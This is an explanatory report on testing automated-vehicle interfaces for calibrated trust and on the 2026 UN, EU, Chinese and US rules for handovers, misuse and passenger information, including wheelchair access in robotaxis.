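Wheelchair users may not get a driverless ride, because Waymo offers them wheelchair-accessible vehicles with human drivers. *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports one activist's accusation and the company's reply that it plans to comply. An instruction such as "Leave the car if you see smoke" would not help a wheelchair user who is riding without a driver and cannot get out alone. The car would have to call for help and open a usable exit without waiting for the rider to act.

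## Testing interfaces and approving them

The findings of an interface test depend on what researchers measure and whether the car does anything wrong during the test. For example, if a manufacturer asked riders only how much they trusted the message "Leave the car if you see smoke," it would not learn that some wheelchair users cannot follow it. Regulators face the same problem when they decide what evidence to require from manufacturers.

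### What each measure reveals

Questionnaires are the most direct way to learn how safe people feel and why. But people can give high ratings to a car that is failing, as they did when a windscreen display showed a planned path running through hazards. Researchers should also ask about the specific situation before the outcome is known, for example, "How many times out of 100 would the car get past these cones without help?" Unlike a general score for "trust in the car", the answer can be compared with the car's actual record at cones.

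Eye tracking shows where people look and for how long, but not what they notice. The same glance can also mean different things. A supervising driver who keeps looking at the road may distrust the car or may be doing the job properly.

Heart rate, sweating and pupil size change from second to second, and researchers can record them without interrupting anyone. They indicate arousal, which may come from fear, effort or excitement. A racing heart behind a braking lorry may be an appropriate reaction. These signals are probably most useful for finding when a passenger became uneasy, so that an interviewer can ask about it afterwards.

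Interventions, such as braking or taking the wheel, directly show whether people are relying on the car. Researchers can't interpret an intervention without knowing whether the car was right, and interventions are misleading if the car was always right, as it was in the motorcycle experiment.

Takeover quality is the measure closest to safety. Researchers can record the shortest time to collision, how sharply the person steered and whether they left their lane. However, a skilled driver may rescue a situation that a good interface would have prevented, and a careless driver may avoid a crash by luck. Researchers also learn little from it about the half-hour before the takeover request.

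### A comparison of two displays

In an invented example, a manufacturer tests two displays with supervising drivers. With design A, drivers leave the car in control 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong. With design B, the figures are 90 and 30 per cent. If the car is wrong in 1 of every 100 encounters, 10,000 encounters give:

| Invented figures | Design A | Design B |
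|---|---|---|
| Car right, driver leaves it alone | 9,405 | 8,910 |
| Car right, driver intervenes needlessly | 495 | 990 |
| Car wrong, driver leaves it alone | 80 | 30 |
| Car wrong, driver intervenes | 20 | 70 |

Drivers rely on the car more with design A, so a trust survey would probably favour it. They also make the correct decision more often with design A, in 9,425 encounters compared with 8,980 for design B. But they let 80 of the car's 100 mistakes pass, compared with 30 for design B.

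Discrimination is how well people's reliance separates cases where the car is right from cases where it is wrong. The gap in reliance between the two is 15 percentage points for design A and 60 for design B. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can test whether design B merely makes drivers warier. It assumes that drivers' sense of how badly the car is doing follows one bell curve when the car is right and another when it is wrong, and that drivers intervene once this sense passes some threshold. A wary driver has a low threshold, whereas a driver with good information has two well-separated curves.

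The distance between the curves, called d′, is

d′ = z(reliance when right) − z(reliance when wrong)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For design A, this is 1.64 − 0.84, or 0.80. For design B, it is 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8. If the manufacturer kept design A and frightened drivers until they let only 30 per cent of mistakes pass, they would leave the car alone only 61 per cent of the time when it was right. Design B achieves 90 per cent, so it must be giving drivers better information.

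Whether design B is worth having still depends on how bad each kind of error is. It prevents 50 uncorrected mistakes but adds 495 needless interventions, so it does less harm overall if an uncorrected mistake is at least ten times as bad as a needless intervention. An uncorrected mistake is easily that much worse than a touch of the brake on an empty road, but it may not be that much worse than swerving into the next lane of a motorway.

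The break-even point also depends on the car's reliability. If the car is wrong in 1 of 20 encounters, as it might be at roadworks, design B becomes better once a mistake is about twice as bad as a needless intervention. If the car is wrong in 1 of 1,000, a mistake has to be 100 times as bad. A display that suits roadworks can therefore be wrong for an open motorway, and a single figure for the whole trip would not show the difference.

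These rates suit a supervising driver. For a fallback user, researchers should instead measure whether the person responds safely to takeover requests and does not intervene when the car is handling the situation.

Robotaxi passengers would rely on the car 100 per cent of the time with either display, but researchers can apply the same reasoning to the choices passengers do have. They could stage one sudden stop in which staying inside is safest, and another in which harmless smoke makes leaving the right decision. A soothing message that kept everyone seated would score perfectly in the first trial but fail the second. Besides measuring comfort, researchers should time how long people take to find the help button, ask what they think will happen next, and see whether they report a danger that the car has missed.

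### Where to run the test

| Setting | Realism | Risk to participants | Control over events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online video | Low; nobody feels the car move or can intervene | None | Almost complete |
| Driving simulator | Moderate; people can act, but a crash cannot hurt them | Mostly motion sickness | High |
| Hidden driver on a real road | High, if people believe that software is driving | Ordinary traffic | Moderate |
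| Test track | Real car and forces, staged traffic | Some, even with soft obstacles | High |
| Public ride | Highest | That of the service itself | Low |

Researchers can cheaply show hundreds of people an online video of the same flawed drive, which makes videos good for comparing wording and graphics. But videos can't show how people would act at the wheel. Simulators can, and they are the only practical way to test how people react when a car unexpectedly steers towards a crash.

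In a hidden-driver study, sometimes called a Wizard of Oz study, a person out of the participant's sight drives while the participant thinks software is in charge. Participants feel real braking and see real traffic, and researchers can try an interface before the driving software exists. But a hidden driver will not make mistakes typical of software, such as taking a statue for a pedestrian, unless researchers script them, and cannot safely act out the worst ones. The method also depends on deceiving participants, so researchers have to tell them the truth afterwards.

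On a test track, a real car can brake for a foam dummy, and passengers can practise leaving by the emergency door. But people know that the staff have planned the event, so they will probably expect something to happen.

Public rides are best for learning how people behave once the novelty has worn off. They are poor for studying failures, because no responsible company would deliberately cause one with a customer on board. If 1 ride in 10,000 went badly wrong, a trial of 1,000 rides would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including such a ride. A sensible programme would use videos to rule out bad designs, test failures in a simulator, repeat the most important results on a track, and then follow real riders for months.

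### Separating correctness, familiarity and stakes

Most of the experiments on displays and explanations kept the car's ability fixed or let it change along with the scene. If a car fails only in strange and dangerous places, researchers cannot tell whether drivers intervened because the display revealed a mistake, because the place was strange or because they were afraid. A better simulator test would separately vary whether the car makes a mistake, how unfamiliar the place is and how dangerous it is. One test scene could be a lane closure where cones lead traffic to the left.

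| What varies | Two versions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The car follows the cones, or heads between them | The road layout and speed |
| Familiarity | The driver has passed this layout five times, or never | Total time spent practising |
| Stakes | The closed lane is empty, or workers are standing in it | The speed and the time left to react |

Speed stays constant because a faster car would both raise the stakes and leave less time to react. The three factors combine into eight situations, and testing each with two displays requires 16 groups of drivers. Each driver should provide only one scored result, because people who have experienced one surprise failure watch for the next, and a layout is no longer unfamiliar once they have seen it.

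With 12 people in each group, the test needs 192 drivers, and 48 drivers per display would face a mistake. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, this gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points in the share of mistakes drivers let pass. The 50-point gap between designs A and B would be easy to detect. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 350 people per display facing a mistake, or about 1,400 drivers in all. Many of the experiments on these displays had 16 to 50 participants.

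The display also has to run on the output of real driving software, including what that software misses, because a display that always turns red before a failure would pass any test. Since nobody can get hurt in the test, drivers should lose some of their pay for a collision and a smaller amount for a needless intervention.

A display that calibrates reliance would make drivers intervene more often when the car is wrong, but no more often when it is right, with both layouts and at both levels of danger. If drivers with the new display intervene more whenever workers are present, even when the car is following the cones, the display has made them respond to danger rather than to the car's errors. If it helps only drivers who have practised the layout, it may fail on the first day of new roadworks.

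### What the UN adopted in June 2026

The new UN rules contain nothing this demanding. The UN's vehicle forum approved them in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members write the rules into their own law. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) dates the adoption of the global regulation to 24 June.

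Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. Its text is document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137. The global regulation is not binding until a country acts on it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it cannot do so must give the forum its reasons in writing.

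The duties that concern people inside the vehicle are mostly general. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes one from the draft global regulation, which requires the system to show immediately whether an attempt to switch on an automated driving feature has worked. This directly addresses one kind of mode confusion, in which a driver presses the button, hears nothing and starts reading in the mistaken belief that the feature is on.

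According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system must also manage changes between automated and manual control, and manufacturers must guard against foreseeable misuse. One such safeguard is disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. This would stop a child from pulling the wheel in a robotaxi, but it would not suit a car with a fallback user, who could no longer correct a mistake.

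Before a person takes over, the system has to judge whether they are "suitably engaged". According to GlobalAutoRegs summaries of later proposals, the June text requires the person to be touching the steering wheel and looking at an area relevant to driving. These checks, like the similar ones in Regulation 157, cannot confirm that the person understands the situation.

The manufacturer has to support its claims with arguments and evidence in a safety case. For instance, it might claim that fallback users respond in time, argue that the alert reaches people who are watching films, and supply a simulator study as evidence. Inside Global Tech notes that a national approval authority reviews the case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the global regulation.

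These descriptions come from before the vote or from later summaries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the last changes, which were mostly renumbering but also changed some requirements for fallback and data recording.

### Draft guidance and the October proposals

A long guidance document accompanies both regulations. It explains the requirements and the kind of evidence that could meet them, but adds no new duties. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives the timetable for the guidance, with a possible final vote in March 2027.

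The wording of this guidance could matter to drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal to divide the area relevant to driving into zones, including the windscreen, mirrors, side windows and instrument display. The person might have to look at one zone or several, depending on the situation. The UN's driver-assistance rules do not count a look at the dashboard as watching the road. Counting it here is defensible, since someone taking over needs to check the speed and the mode, but the dashboard should never be the only zone they have looked at.

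In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, proposed amendments on handovers, none of which is binding.

| Moment | What the amendments would require |
|---|---|
| Before the handover | An early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the handover |
| At the start | Signals to more than one sense, and an end to films and games that the car provides |
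| During the handover | Stronger warnings if the person is not responding, and a gradual release of control that the car can reverse |
| Before the car lets go | The person is in a position to drive, has looked at the relevant areas and has responded appropriately |
| If time runs out | The car brings itself to a safe stop and tells the person why the handover ended |

Several of these duties already apply to automated lane keeping on motorways under Regulation 157. A manufacturer that chose approval under the newer regulation could therefore face less specific rules about handovers, at least for a while. The most interesting addition is the requirement for an appropriate response, because it goes beyond checking that the driver is holding the wheel and watching the road. Its value would depend on whether braking by reflex counts as an appropriate response.

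The amendment on early notices would help with planned events, because a manufacturer might leave out a quiet message two kilometres before an exit if that message legally started the handover.

Two other October papers concern passengers. The European Commission proposed that companies have a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and the United Kingdom suggested considering what a car must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Robotaxi passengers in San Francisco faced both problems during the 2025 power cut.

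These changes will take time. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to China's rules that also follows the UN talks, reports that seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, asked the forum in November to authorise the next phase of work. It gives a target of January 2028 for the first draft amendments and a deadline of January 2029 for the last. Manufacturers could be selling cars approved under the June text well before then.

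### Rules in the EU, China and the United States

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | What they cover for people inside |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Handovers and misuse |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted, but binding only through national law | Handovers, misuse and feedback when switching on |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Risks to occupants; misuse and override in automated parking |
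| China's GB 44721-2026 | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Clear signals, driver readiness, published limits and training |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary and under revision | Possible chapters on interfaces and accessibility |

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. Since 2022, EU law has allowed such vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit in March for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

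If people are allowed to stay in the car while it parks itself, the manufacturer must guard against foreseeable misuse by them. Otherwise, the system must not operate with a person or animal inside. In one test, someone inside operates the controls while the car is driving itself, and the car must then continue as the manufacturer said it would. The test doesn't check whether the person expected that response.

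China has gone further in telling users about limits. On 30 July it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), the standard requires disclosure of the system's limits and the user's responsibilities through dashboards, websites and other channels as well as the owner's manual. Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to resume control. Independent testers confirm the manufacturer's results in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the June draft gave models already on the market until August 2028 to comply.

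Local Chinese rules can be more concrete about stranded vehicles. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes measures for tests and demonstrations that Shanghai put into effect on 30 October. If a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the operator must send staff within 15 minutes. Each vehicle needs its own remote safety officer unless the authorities approve a lower ratio, down to one officer for three vehicles. An inspector can check both the response time and the staffing ratio, though neither guarantees that a passenger will have a helpful conversation with staff.

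In the United States, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the list of possible chapters that NHTSA presented to the UN group in October includes interfaces, accessible design, remote assistance and work zones. The public can comment until 31 July 2027. Companies will not have to follow the final guidance, but they must still recall vehicles with safety defects, as Waymo did after its cars entered closed lanes.

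### Objections and replies

The UN text contains few numbers, and Sidley points out that it sets no objective, quantitative standard for performance. In March, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group answered this indirectly, explaining that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That approach has advantages for interfaces, because a fixed test could become a target for designers, and a time limit that suits a motorway car is irrelevant to a robotaxi.

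But the value of a safety case depends on how well the assessor can judge it. In October, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and said it was unclear how to assess the duties on user information. Regulation 157 shows that requirements for handovers can be numerical. The guidance may fill part of the gap in assessment, though authorities will be free to interpret it differently.

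*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, by the safety campaign group ETSC, argues that looking at the road does not guarantee readiness, a limit of eye monitoring that UNECE also acknowledges. ETSC was writing about supervised assistance, where the danger is greater, but the point also applies to the last seconds of a handover. The amendments ETSC supported in October partly address this problem. China's disclosure and training requirements partly address the FIA's complaint that proof of good driving does not show that ordinary people can operate the car.

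Carmakers have objected more to differences between national rules than to their content. OICA, the carmakers' international association, said in March that it was satisfied with the UN text but asked for more harmonised rules on using the technology. China's representative welcomed the text while announcing more detailed national provisions, and SESEC now advises European companies to estimate the cost of adapting to them. The case for common rules is strong for signals, because a driver who hires a car abroad should not have to learn a new takeover sound. It is weaker for test evidence, because a country that demands better tests than its neighbours may be the first to find a fault.

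The United Kingdom has also examined whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model. The UK paper lists several difficulties, including dividing up the requirements, withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. Interfaces would make these worse, because if one company supplies the software and another designs the screen, each could pass its own checks without anyone testing whether drivers understand the combination.

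### Whether any rule requires calibrated trust

None of the duties described above requires manufacturers to show that people trust the car appropriately. China's disclosure rule comes closest in purpose, but publishing a limit on a website does not show that drivers know it or act on it at the right moment.

An authority might not need a new regulation to ask for such evidence. If a safety case depends on a person doing the right thing, the assessor could ask how often people rely on the car when it is right and how often they do so when it is wrong, with separate figures for ordinary and unfamiliar situations. For a robotaxi, the assessor could ask how many first-time passengers, including disabled passengers, stay inside when they should and how many get out when they should.

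Monitoring after approval could supply more evidence. In October, the European Commission presented two indicators intended to reveal danger before a crash, tested on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

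Those indicators describe driving. Similar ones for supervising drivers could count how often they override a car that is driving adequately and how often they fail to correct one that isn't. Unnecessary overrides are fairly easy to extract from a car's records. Missed corrections are harder to find, because a car that does not recognise a closed lane would not record a mistake there, so someone would have to review a sample of apparently uneventful trips.
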